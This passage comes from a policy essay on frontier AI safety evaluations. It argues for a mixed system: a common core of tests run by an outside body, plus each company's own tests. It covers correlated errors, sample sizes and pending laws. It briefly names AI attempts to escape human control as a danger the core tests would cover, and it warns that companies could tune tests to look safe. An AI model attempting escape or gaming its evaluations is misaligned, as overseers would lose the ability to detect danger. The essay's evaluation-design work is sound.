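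A single method can also cause every company to miss the same danger. Suppose three companies each use a method that misses a certain danger 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% if they shared one method. Real methods have some errors in common, so using several helps less than this, but the benefit can still be large. OpenAI found that a label in the software for its protein test revealed the answers. If every developer had used that test, the same flaw could have distorted all their results.

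This is a good argument against requiring companies to use only the common test, but a weak one against having a common test, because companies can also run their own.

### A common core with each company's own tests

Under a mixed system, every frontier model would undergo the same small set of tests, and each developer would add others of its choice. An outside tester would run the shared tests both on a uniform harness and with the best set-up it could find. The shared tests would cover only dangers that matter for every frontier model, such as help with biological weapons, hacking and attempts to escape human control. Developers could use their own tests to explore newer threats or weaknesses particular to their models.

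The core tests would have to be fairly long. With 400 independent questions, the 95% interval for the gap between two models that each score about 50% is roughly plus or minus seven points. The body could therefore put models into broad bands rather than rank them on differences of a point or two. It could also reserve part of each test for new questions and retire any test once all the leading models score close to 100%.

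A company's own tests could justify extra safeguards, but they shouldn't be able to cancel a worrying result on the core tests. Otherwise, a company could keep designing tests until one made its model look safe. The drawback is that companies would have less reason to run extra tests, since the results could only hurt them. The outside tester could reduce this problem by reading the company's results and then adding a few tests of its own.

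Reporting rules would apply to every test, so a company would describe the conditions of its own tests as fully as those of the core tests. Competitors couldn't rank their models on the company's own tests, but they might notice a useful one and propose it for the core. Good methods could spread this way, with other developers trying them before anyone made them mandatory.

SAFA could run a core like this without the power to punish anyone. It would need access to models, funding that companies couldn't withdraw after a bad result, and the right to publish. It could also name the frontier developers that refused to take part, as MLCommons does for some missing models. But a company with a dangerous model might accept the embarrassment of being named, and only a law could make it take the test.

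Some of the companies involved say they want such a law. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on models' capabilities. This was on 9 September, less than a week before the company confirmed its work on the standards body. Congress is considering several bills, but California may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state published proposals in November for mandatory safety standards and independent monitors inside AI companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them from January. If several developers had already tried a core, the state could adopt a tested method, though it would first have to check that the companies hadn't made it too easy.
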